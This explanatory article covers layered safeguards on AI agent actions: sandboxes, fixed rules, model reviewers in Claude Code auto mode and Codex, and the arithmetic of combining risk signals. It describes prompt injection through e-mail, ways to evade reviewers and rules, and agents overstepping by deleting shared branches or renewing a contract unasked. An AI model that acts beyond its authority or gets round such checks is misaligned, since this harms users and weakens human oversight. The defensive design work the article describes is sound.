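# Defence in depth for AI agent actions: combining risk signals and deciding what a human must review

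## What it means to layer checks on an AI agent's actions

Defence in depth means guarding against a hazard with several safeguards, so that if one fails, another can still stop or limit the harm. Nuclear engineers developed the idea, medicine adopted a version of it, and AI developers now apply it to agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or sending messages. In a separate post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic contrasts a chatbot, which answers a question, with an agent, which plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats the cycle until it finishes the task or needs something from a person.

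### The moment before execution

To send an e-mail or delete a file, the model inside an agent produces a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its inputs. For an e-mail, the inputs could be the message, the address and an attachment. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request. From here on, an *agent action* means one step that the agent proposes to take through a tool.

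Most of the safeguards discussed below act after the agent proposes an action and before that action is carried out. A *check* is any safeguard that examines or limits an action. It may be a fixed rule, a second AI model, a person, or a sandbox (a closed-off environment where the agent can reach only certain files and networks). The system can then allow the action, deny it, or *escalate* it, which means passing it to a slower or more authoritative decision-maker and eventually to a human.

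OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes one deployed system. The agent works inside its sandbox without asking for approval. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, it sends a request to a separate reviewer agent, which approves or denies the request and gives a reason. An approved action runs. After a denial, the agent has to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

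Many products start out by asking a person to approve every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. The first problem with this is volume. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative picture of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay within the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would interrupt the user under manual approval. At half a minute per request, the user would spend six hours on approvals while the agent waits. If a *model reviewer* (an AI model, separate from the acting agent, that approves or denies proposed actions) takes the user's place, it approves 713 of the 720 and denies 7. The agent finds a safer route in four of those seven cases, so the other three go to the user. These counts measure interruptions and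 don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

The second difficulty is that people bypass the interruptions or stop paying attention to them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had written a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", which comes close to allowing everything, since a Python script can do almost anything the user's account can do. Others keep approving prompts but stop reading them, which designers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness on its own, because most proposed actions are harmless and an attentive person would accept most of them too.

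Anthropic's autonomy study found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Part of that gap may come from experienced users, who grant agents more freedom and probably bring harder tasks. Asking for human review less often might still be enough, because only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in the study looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context, so that figure is an estimate. If it is roughly right, a person who reviewed only irreversible actions would see about eight in every thousand.

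### An example: the customer file

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads its support inbox, looks up records and sends replies. An e-mail arrives from a sender the company has never dealt with, asking for a customer's file to be sent to an outside address that nobody at the company has ever written to. The agent finds the file and proposes e-mailing it to that address.

This e-mail could have an innocent explanation or at least two bad ones. The sender may be the customer's new accountant, asking with the customer's permission, or a stranger using a pretext to collect personal data. The e-mail may also carry a prompt injection, an instruction that someone plants in material the agent reads in order to hijack the agent. Anthropic gives the example of an e-mail that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to an attacker. The proposed action is the same in every case. Whatever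 decides how to handle it must rely on *risk signals*, the outputs of checks or features of the action that count towards stopping or escalating it.

| Risk signal | Kind | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains a customer's private data | Stakes | A leak would hurt someone outside the company |
| The message leaves the company | Stakes | The company loses control of the copy |
| Nobody can take the message back | Stakes | A mistake is permanent |
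| The address is new | Evidence | No past correspondence vouches for the recipient |
| The request comes from a stranger's text | Evidence | The stranger has no authority over the agent |
| No employee asked for the transfer | Evidence | Authorisation is missing, whatever the e-mail claims |

An *evidence signal* makes it more likely that the action is wrong or unauthorised. A *stakes signal* indicates how much harm would follow if it were wrong. An action can easily trigger one kind of signal without the other. For example, a company that e-mails its payroll to an outside auditor every month triggers all three stakes signals even though it is doing nothing wrong.

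Existing rules would catch the customer-file action in different ways. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviewer replaces the user's approval. Anthropic's default rules for this mode block sending internal data outside and sending data to a service the user never specified. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not what the agent has read, so a cleverly written e-mail cannot persuade it directly. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the guidance calls for human approval of actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse, and one of its examples is network egress, the movement of data out of the organisation's network. Read literally, that covers every e-mail the support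 agent sends outside the organisation, which would again give people too many actions to review.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Comparing checks requires counting their errors. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 10,020 proposed actions are harmful and the other 10,000 are harmless. The *base rate*, the share of proposed actions that are harmful, is about 0.2%.

A check that flags 15 of the 20 harmful actions and lets 5 through has a *miss rate* of 25%, which is the share of harmful actions it fails to flag. If it also flags 100 of the 10,000 harmless actions, its *false-alarm rate* is 1%. Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. The reviewer then receives 115 flagged actions, of which only 15 are harmful. Nearly seven in every eight flags are false because the base rate is low. Harmful actions are so rare that even 1% of the harmless ones outnumber them.

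Real checks trade missed harmful actions against false alarms. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic measured it, has two stages. A quick first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of a set of real overreaching actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary traffic. A second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged. With both in place, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The false-alarm rate was measured on 10,000 actions but the miss rate on only 52, so a conventional 95% interval around the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Such a difference in sample size is typical, because harmless actions are plentiful and somebody has to find and label the harmful ones.

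With several checks, the number that matters is the *joint miss rate*, the share of harmful actions that every check misses. In the earlier example, the first check missed 5 of 20 harmful actions. If a second check misses 4 of the 20, the joint miss rate depends on how much their misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the second check misses a fifth of the 5 that the first let through, so one action gets past both and the joint miss rate is 5%. If all 4 of the second check's misses are among those 5, the rate is 20%. If the misses don't overlap at all, the rate is zero.

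So two checks with miss rates of 25% and 20% can have a joint miss rate anywhere from zero to 20%, and you can't work out the joint rate from the individual rates alone. The second check's *new coverage* is the set of harmful actions that it catches and the existing checks miss. Here that is between one and five actions. Regardless of its new coverage, the second check also raises false alarms, adding up to 100 if its false-alarm rate is also 1%.

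### Preventing, detecting and limiting damage

Safeguards also differ in how they reduce harm. Some prevent it by making an action impossible for the agent, whether or not anyone recognises the action as harmful. If the support agent has no access to customer files, or can write only to addresses already on record, the stranger's request fails. Others detect problems, such as a model reviewer that assesses the proposed message, a scanner that looks for planted instructions in incoming mail, or a monitor that checks the logs. Detecting a problem before the action is executed can still stop it, but after that, detection can only trigger a response. Still others limit the damage. The company might have the agent send an expiring link instead of the file, remove account numbers, or limit the agent to one customer record an hour.

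A rough formula shows how they fit together:

expected harm = harmful actions proposed × joint miss rate × average damage per action that gets through

Prevention and timely detection reduce the middle term, the joint miss rate. Limits reduce the last term, the average damage, even when every reviewer has been fooled. By this calculation, halving either term is worth the same. A team that measures only how many bad actions it blocks will overlook the value of reducing the damage from those it misses.

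### Where the idea comes from

Nuclear safety has long distinguished prevention from limitation. The best-known statement of the distinction is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), known to engineers as INSAG-10, which the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It elaborates a five-level scheme from 1988, in which each level comes into play when the one before it fails. The right-hand column below is a loose analogy with the customer file and does not come from the IAEA.

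| Level | Objective | Means in a nuclear plant | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation | The agent can open only the files its task requires |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation, detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | A rule holds any message to a new outside address |
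| 3 | Control accidents the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | A reviewer denies the held message |
| 4 | Control severe conditions, stop them progressing | Complementary measures, accident management | Staff cut off the agent's access after a leak |
| 5 | Mitigate the effects of a significant release | Off-site emergency response | The company warns the customer |

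In the report, the IAEA group puts prevention first, reasoning that measures to keep a plant in its normal state are generally more effective and more predictable than measures to respond once it has left that state. The group also says that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. The scheme depends on the independence of its levels, which the group calls "a key element", and the group warns that a fire, flood or earthquake can cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it at the same time.

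Independence also makes the reliability of each level easier to measure. When several independent levels back each other up, each needs only moderate reliability, and moderate failure rates show up in ordinary operation. With fewer levels, or levels that depend on each other, each must be so reliable that its failures are too rare to measure well. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), by the same advisory group, concludes that the concept remains valid after more than 25 years of use, but that plants need more adequate independence between the levels and better mitigation alongside prevention.

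The other source of the idea is James Reason's (2000) *British Medical Journal* article *Human error*, which compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and unlike those in real cheese, they keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

Reason, a psychologist, traced the holes to two causes. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as when a tired employee approves the customer-file message without reading it. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers built in earlier, and they can lie dormant for years. The "python" rule is a latent condition in an agent system. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because people can find and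 fix them before anything goes wrong.

The picture can mislead in two ways. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health-research agency, cautions that it may suggest the holes are independent when they are not. In an emergency, for example, haste can undermine all three of a hospital's usual checks against operating on the wrong side of the body. The second limitation matters more for agents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the metaphor emphasises randomness over deliberate action. The stranger who writes to the support agent may be acting deliberately, and can keep rewording the e-mail until it gets past every check.

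### When does another check help?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection from layered safeguards can depend on whether they fail independently. Suppose there are ten safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. The paper is about techniques for training safe AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to checks on an agent's actions. Real sets of checks will mostly fall somewhere between these two extremes.

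Anyone who builds or judges such a system therefore needs to know when another check lowers the chance of harm and when it only takes time or reassures people. Suppose the company in the example wants one more safeguard on its customer files. It could add a second model reviewer with the same e-mail and instructions as the first, or it could have an employee call the customer, on the number already on record, to ask whether the request is genuine. The call is slower and will annoy some customers, but it relies on information that the stranger's e-mail cannot change, whereas the second reviewer may well make the same mistakes as the first.

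## Sorting actions by risk and choosing the checks

Phoning the customer makes sense for one odd request, but the company can't do it for every reply the agent sends, so it has to decide beforehand which actions warrant that much effort. To do this, it lists what the agent can do, describes each action by its features, sorts the actions into categories, and then chooses the checks for each category.

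### Listing what the agent can do

An entry such as "access to the ticket system" is too coarse because it may cover searching tickets, changing records, messaging outsiders or administering the whole service. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, treats these as different risks. For the support agent, the list might contain separate entries for searching the inbox, opening a customer record, editing a record, replying to an address on file, and writing to any other address.

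OpenAI advises recording an owner and an expected effect for each capability, then testing capabilities together. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak a record, although neither capability can do so alone. An update may also let a read-only connector change data, so OpenAI recommends keeping the new function disabled until its owner has reviewed it.

For each entry, the company should ask what the agent can do before somebody else has to decide. If the support agent can draft messages but needs approval to send them, the worst it can do alone seems to be to write an unsent draft. That holds only if the agent has no other way to send data out, such as a web request with customer data in the URL.

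### Describing an action by its features

Six features cover most of what a check needs to know.

| Feature | Question to ask | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can the company undo the action, and at what cost? | Stakes |
| Reach | How many people, files or systems does it affect? | Stakes |
| Data sensitivity | Does it expose secrets or personal data? | Stakes |
| Destination | Does anything leave the company? | Stakes |
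| | Does anyone there know the recipient? | Evidence |
| Authority | Did the user ask for this action, or only for something related to it? | Evidence |
| Origin | Did the instruction come from the user, or from material the agent read? | Evidence |

People easily confuse the two kinds of signal because an irreversible action feels suspicious, but irreversibility affects how much harm a mistake does and doesn't help find the mistakes. Suppose the support agent sends 1,000 e-mails in a month and two of them are wrong. Nobody can recall an e-mail, so all 1,000 are irreversible, and knowing this leaves the chance that a given e-mail is wrong at 2 in 1,000. Now suppose that 20 of the e-mails fall outside what the company asked the agent to do, and that both wrong ones are among them. An e-mail in that group has a 2 in 20 chance of being wrong, which is fifty times higher.

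This distinction may be less clear in real data. Thieves prefer actions that nobody can undo, so irreversible actions could be over-represented among a company's incidents. A team with labelled records can check this, since a feature is evidence that an action is wrong to the extent that it is more common among wrong actions than right ones.

In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the user had named those shared branches and asked for their deletion, the same command would have been acceptable, even though it would have been just as irreversible.

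An agent's authority also has to depend on its task, because access to a tool is weak evidence of what the user wanted done with it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor is approved and the price is within the payment limit, so every technical control would allow a renewal. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

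No single evidence signal covers every cause of trouble. Anthropic lists four causes: an agent that oversteps in its eagerness to help, an honest mistake, a planted instruction, and a model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. An instruction's origin can show that it was planted, but origin doesn't help catch an overeager agent, which is acting on a real user's request. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy will describe its action as harmless, so the company using the agent should disregard that description and check what the action would affect using the system that holds the database.

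### Sorting the actions into categories

Most stakes signals depend on the tool and the resource, so the company can assess them before the agent starts work. Evidence becomes available only with each request. It is therefore practical to sort actions into categories by their stakes and use the evidence to decide how to handle each action within its category.

Four categories are enough to begin with:

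- **Low stakes:** the effects stay inside the company, and someone can undo them.
- **Moderate stakes:** the action leaves the company or is awkward to undo, but touches one person or one small task.
- **High stakes:** the action discloses private data, commits money or destroys something the company can't restore.
- **Forbidden:** the action has no legitimate place in the agent's job, whatever anyone says in its favour.

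*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly combines fixed properties of an operation with signals that vary by request, such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. In AWS's baseline, reading needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need a stricter check.

That baseline is a reasonable start but needs adjusting for both changes and reads. A coding agent changes files constantly, and having a person review every small change would bring back the flood of approvals. Reading is harmless only if the data isn't then sent elsewhere. As a middle course, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing reads outside its working folders the first time it uses its file-reading tools there, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

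AWS also warns against letting a language model make the final decision on an action's category if the model has read the same untrusted content as the request. A stranger's e-mail could cause it to label a dangerous action low-risk. AWS wants fixed logic to set the category, with a model's classification as an optional input that the fixed logic re-checks. This is sound advice for sorting actions, but it leaves open the harder judgement of what an instruction covers, because no fixed rule can work out whether "clean up old branches" includes the branches on the server.

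### What each kind of check can catch

| Check | What it examines | What escapes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and hard blocks | Who is acting, which tool, which resource | A harmful use of access the agent legitimately has | Setting them up, and refusing the rare valid exception |
| Sandbox | Attempts to reach files or networks outside the boundary | Damage inside the boundary | Configuration for each new capability |
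| Fixed rules | Patterns in the command, address or amount | The same effect in a form the author didn't foresee | Upkeep, but almost no delay |
| Input scanner | Material on its way to the agent | Polite, ordinary-looking requests, and the agent's own errors | A scan for each piece of material |
| Model reviewer | The proposed action and selected context | Facts missing from that context | A model call, a delay and some wrong verdicts |
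| Human approval | What the screen shows, plus the person's own knowledge | Whatever the screen leaves out or the person skips | Interruption and attention |
| Later audit | The request, the action and its result | Nothing in the log, but the action has already happened | Storage, privacy and staff time |

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but their gaps are easy to underestimate. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that asks for approval before any command beginning "git push", which uploads code to a server. If the agent inserts an option between the two words, the command does the same thing but no longer matches the rule. Rules that allow commands can also match too much, so a rule meant to allow one narrow command may let through a destructive argument that its author never considered. Claude Code has a setting that closes this second gap by suspending the user's allow rules for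 shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and sending those commands to the model reviewer, which adds a wait each time.

OpenAI recommends putting each check as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that the payment system enforces the spending threshold and the network blocks unapproved destinations. These limits hold however the agent arrived at the action. A model reviewer can spot an ambiguous case and recommend escalation, but OpenAI calls this check advisory and says it should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

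Audit happens too late to stop an action, but it can use information that no earlier check had. When security software on an employee's machine raises an alert about Codex, OpenAI (2026) has a separate AI agent review the original request, tool calls, approvals and results. The agent passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the alert reflects normal behaviour, a harmless mistake or a real incident.

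The table suggests an order for assigning checks. Permissions and sandboxes come first, because they work even when nobody recognises the danger. Fixed rules suit features that software can read directly from the action, such as an address or a sum of money. A model reviewer is worth using where the answer depends on meaning. A person should review the high-stakes cases where they know, or can find out, something that the system can't.

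### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes proposed for merging into a project). The agent reads the code, rewrites two files and then proposes a force-push, which overwrites the version history on the shared server.

An input probe scans all material before the agent reads it. If a file or web page looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. The suspicious text still reaches the agent, so protection depends on whether the agent heeds the warning and on the checks that follow.

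The agent's actions go through three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user rules.** Reading and searching change nothing, so they run at once. The user's own rules also apply here, except for very broad permissions such as the "python" rule, which auto mode sets aside because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The two rewritten files go through without review, since version control (software that keeps earlier versions) lets the developer inspect and reverse the changes.
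3. **Everything else.** The force-push goes to the model reviewer, as do most other shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.

Changes to certain protected files, including Claude Code's own configuration, skip this order and go to the reviewer even if a user's rule allows them.

The reviewer receives the developer's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also withholds the results of tool calls to guard against planted instructions, but this means the reviewer can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number and the developer never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

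Anthropic compared this arrangement with two alternatives. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The test set of overreaching actions is small, so this is modest evidence for the choice.

To judge the force-push, the reviewer works out what the command would do in practice. If the agent has written a script and now wants to run it, the reviewer assesses the contents of the script. It then compares the action with a list of block rules, which in March 2026 had more than twenty entries in four groups:

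- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for instance by turning off logs
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust
- bypassing other people's review or disturbing their work

The block rules are followed by exceptions for known harmless cases, and then by the user's intent. A list of trusted places determines what counts as "outside". By default, the list contains little more than the project's own folder and the servers already linked to it. An organisation adds other trusted places in plain sentences.

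By August 2026 Anthropic had added hard denies, which no user request can override. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, hard denies come first and always block. Soft denies come next, and a listed exception or an explicit request can lift them. "Force-push this branch" counts as explicit, but "clean up the repo" does not. One developer's exception can lift a soft deny set by the whole company. The built-in hard deny covers sending data outside, so a developer who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations that need a complete ban should still use an ordinary deny rule in centrally managed settings, which takes effect before the reviewer is consulted.

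When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After repeated blocks, the system brings in the user. An extra check is needed when the agent hands work to a second agent, because the second agent sees the first agent's instruction as a request from the user. An unauthorised task would therefore appear authorised.

On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A 22 October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) extends the default to most Claude apps. The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5. Releases since the August switch block the agent from requesting a cloud machine's own credentials, and from posting a link to a public sharing service when the web address contains the shared content. Other rules have become looser. The March defaults blocked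 uploading code directly to a project's main branch, but auto mode now permits this if the content passes the other rules.

### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but accepted something the user had said as permission. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that single approval as covering later actions too.

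The distinction between stakes and evidence helps explain this. The stakes are largely visible in the command. A force-push, for example, overwrites history no matter who runs it. But the reviewer has to infer consent from a loosely worded sentence, often written before anyone had this action in mind. It finds a sentence on the right subject and doesn't check whether that sentence covers the damage the action could do. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the reviewer may also let a risky action through when it knows too little about the user's systems.

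Hard denies avoid the problem for a few actions by blocking them whether or not the user consents. Several newer block rules instead specify what consent must contain. For example, before material from a sensitive file can go into a shared code change, the user must have named both the source and the destination. Checking the user's messages for those two details is easier for the reviewer than judging the spirit of a request. A company can do the same in its own rules by replacing "the customer agreed", which is open to interpretation, with a condition that a check can verify, such as "the customer named this file and this address, from an address on record".

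### Codex's sandbox boundary and Auto-review

In Codex, the sandbox determines which actions get reviewed. Under the default settings that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the agent can read files, edit inside chosen folders and run local commands, all without network access. Administrators and users can add exceptions. In OpenAI's own set-up, the agent can reach expected web domains but not blocked ones, which include a public text-sharing site. It needs approval to reach an unfamiliar domain.

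OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what triggers a review: a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, a blocked network request, an edit outside the permitted folders, a visit to a new website, or a call to an outside tool that is set to require approval. Each of these would otherwise pause for the user, but Auto-review has a separate agent decide whether to approve it, without changing the acting agent's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues separate the roles because the acting agent's training rewards finishing the task, which gives it a reason to treat approval as an obstacle.

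The reviewer gets a condensed record of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact action proposed. The reviewer can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. It then weighs the likely harm against what the user authorised, and may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. After a denial, the acting agent must not try to get the same result another way. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

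Unlike auto mode's reviewer, Codex's reviewer reads tool outputs and the agent's updates, so it can trace where a job number came from, but planted text can also reach it. OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic's comparison favours withholding tool outputs and the agent's updates, but it used Anthropic's own reviewer, so the result may not hold for a different model with different instructions.

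The other difference is in which actions get reviewed. Codex's reviewer never examines an action that the sandbox already permits, so deleting the only copy of a file in the project folder could go ahead unreviewed. Claude Code sends most shell commands to its reviewer, including those that act inside the project. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, it also checks for such work and reports the result to the reviewer. Codex needs fewer reviews but depends more on somebody setting the sandbox boundary well. If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the boundary to allow a narrow folder or a precise command, rather than training the reviewer to approve those actions.

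Anthropic's August post mentions a new version of OpenAI's Auto-review from the week before, so details from the spring, such as the use of GPT-5.4 as the reviewing model, may be out of date.

### Eight actions sorted

The table below applies the procedure to eight actions. The payroll file and the customer file fall into the same category because both actions release private data that can't be taken back. They get different treatment because only one comes with evidence that something is wrong.

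| Action | Stakes | Evidence that it is wrong | Category | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a customer's order to answer their question | Private data, but it stays inside | None | Low | Permission for that record only, log |
| Correct a typing error in a help article | An earlier version exists | None | Low | Permission to edit articles, occasional audit |
| Reply to a customer at the address on file | Leaves the company, affects one person | None | Moderate | Address rule, model reviewer |
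| Send the monthly payroll file to the outside auditor | Private data, beyond recall | None: known address, standing instruction | High | Narrow rule for this file, address and date, then audit |
| Send a customer's file to a new address at a stranger's request | Private data, beyond recall | Unknown recipient, request from outside, no employee asked | High | Rule holds the message, employee phones the customer |
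| Delete shared branches after "clean up old branches" | Other people's work, hard to restore | The user named no branches | High | Model reviewer blocks, user confirms a list of names |
| Renew a lapsing subscription while processing invoices | Money and a contract | Outside the task | High | Payment system requires human approval |
| Post the company's passwords on a public site | Severe and permanent | Irrelevant to the decision | Forbidden | Hard block, network block, alert to security staff |

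## Combining several risk signals into one decision

The stranger's request for a customer's file triggers six risk signals, while a routine reply to a customer might trigger one or two. The company needs a rule that turns any combination of signals into a single decision to allow, deny or escalate the action. Engineers working with several surveillance sensors faced the same problem in the 1980s and developed much of the mathematics below.

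We can compare the rules using an invented example. An agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. The system reads three evidence signals, each of which either fires or does not.

| Signal | Fires on harmful actions | Fires on harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 4% |
| C | 50% | 10% |

The calculations assume that signals A and B fire independently of each other, both among harmful actions and among harmless ones. Real signals often repeat one another, so the results somewhat overstate how well combining them works.

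### Counting the signals

The simplest rule escalates an action if any of the three signals fires. It misses a harmful action only when none of them fires, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5), so it catches 9.6 of the 10 harmful actions on average. But at least one signal also fires on 18% of harmless actions (1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.9), which produces about 1,790 false alarms.

Requiring all three signals to fire has the opposite effect. This rule flags only 24% of the harmful actions, but it also flags only 2 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Requiring at least two of the three gives a result in between.

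| Rule | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any signal | 9.6 | 1,790 | 0.5% |
| At least two of three | 7.0 | 106 | 6% |
| All three | 2.4 | 2 | 55% |

Escalating whenever any signal fires makes most sense if each signal detects a different kind of problem. A scanner for planted instructions won't fire on an overeager agent that deletes shared branches, so requiring both the scanner and another check to fire would let the deletion through. But each added signal brings its own false alarms. Ten independent signals that each fire on 2% of harmless actions would together flag about 18% of them.

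The "all" rule is too lax to decide what a person reviews, because an attacker can evade it by avoiding only the easiest of the three signals. It suits automatic denial better, where no person will correct a false alarm. In the example, more than half of the actions it flags are harmful.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that engineers can use the "any", "all" and "at least k of n" rules without prior knowledge of the system. This helps a company that has just deployed an agent and has no incident records yet.

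A vote among several signals can outperform every one of them. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) shows this for independent, equally good sensors. Combining two such sensors cannot detect more targets than one sensor does at the same false-alarm rate, but combining three or more can. In the paper's example, four sensors each detect 95% of targets and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the system raises an alarm whenever at least two sensors do, it detects 99.95% of targets and its false-alarm rate falls to 1.4%.

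Signals on an agent's actions are rarely equally good, and when they differ, a vote gives the poor ones too much influence. Signal C fires on 10% of harmless actions and signal B on only 4%, but a vote counts them equally.

A system can also count risk signals over time. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and brings in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. Repeated denials suggest that the agent keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, even if no single denial justified an interruption.

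### How a second check can raise the miss rate

Auto mode's reviewer has two stages, and the second checks only the actions that the first has flagged. Auto mode therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which is an "all" rule with two signals. The second stage can clear a flagged action but can't catch one that the first stage let through, so adding it cannot lower the miss rate and may well raise it.

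Both stages receive the same input except for the final instruction, which tells the first stage to answer in one word and the second to reason carefully. In Anthropic's measurements, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised misses on 52 real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%, or about five more actions. Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

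If these rates held for the 10,000 actions in the example, the first stage alone would catch 9.3 of the 10 harmful actions and raise 849 false alarms, while the two stages together would catch 8.3 and raise 40. Adding the second stage would therefore avoid about 809 false alarms but miss roughly one more harmful action. That would be worthwhile if a missed harmful action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

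False alarms cost little in auto mode because the agent usually finds another route. If each false alarm costs 50 cents, the second stage loses money once the average miss costs more than about $390. This figure is rough because the error rates come from different sets of actions, but it suggests treating routine and high-stakes work differently. A company could keep both stages for routine work and, on its production systems, send any action the first stage flags directly to a person.

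### Severity labels and point scores

Another approach is to give each signal a label, such as low, medium or high, and apply the highest label to the action. This prevents low labels from offsetting a serious warning. An action that would publish the company's passwords is still labelled high even if ten other signals are low.

Rating an action by its highest risk label fails when several moderate concerns add up to a serious one. A new address, a request from a stranger and a file containing personal data might each rate as medium. An action that involves all three would still rate as medium.

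A single scale also hides the difference between stakes and evidence. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a security design for coding agents in which the check on each tool call sorts information into five ranks: trusted, sanitised, derived, untrusted and sensitive. Sensitive information gets the top rank wherever it came from, so a payroll file the company told its agent to send has the same label as a customer file a stranger asked for. To compensate, the design keeps a separate record, across files and agents, of how trustworthy and how sensitive each item is.

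Someone also has to assign the labels. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for screening agents' tool calls, lists the subjectivity of its risk levels as a limitation.

Point scores, or weighted sums, let moderate concerns add up. The company assigns points to each signal, adds the points for those that fire, and escalates the action if the total reaches a threshold. The scores are easy to adjust, but arbitrary weights produce arbitrary decisions, and mixing stakes with evidence makes those decisions worse. Suppose every signal is worth one point and the threshold is three. The monthly payroll e-mail scores three on its stakes alone, so someone has to review it every month. If a stranger's e-mail gets the agent to change a customer's delivery address in the company's records, the change scores only two, one point because the request came from a stranger's text and one because no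 employee asked for it, so it goes ahead without review.

The company can fix both faults by deriving the weights of the evidence signals from data and by leaving the stakes out of the sum until it has estimated the probability of harm.

### Weighing each signal by its likelihood ratio

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine yes-or-no decisions from independent detectors of different quality. Their rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence changes the odds of something:

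odds of harm after the signals = odds of harm before × (chance of these signals if the action is harmful ÷ chance of these signals if it is harmless)

If the signals are independent, the fraction in brackets is the product of one factor for each signal, called that signal's likelihood ratio. When a signal fires, its ratio is the share of harmful actions on which it fires divided by the share of harmless actions on which it fires. When it does not fire, its ratio is the share of harmful actions on which it does not fire divided by the same share for harmless actions.

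| Signal | Ratio if it fires | Ratio if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
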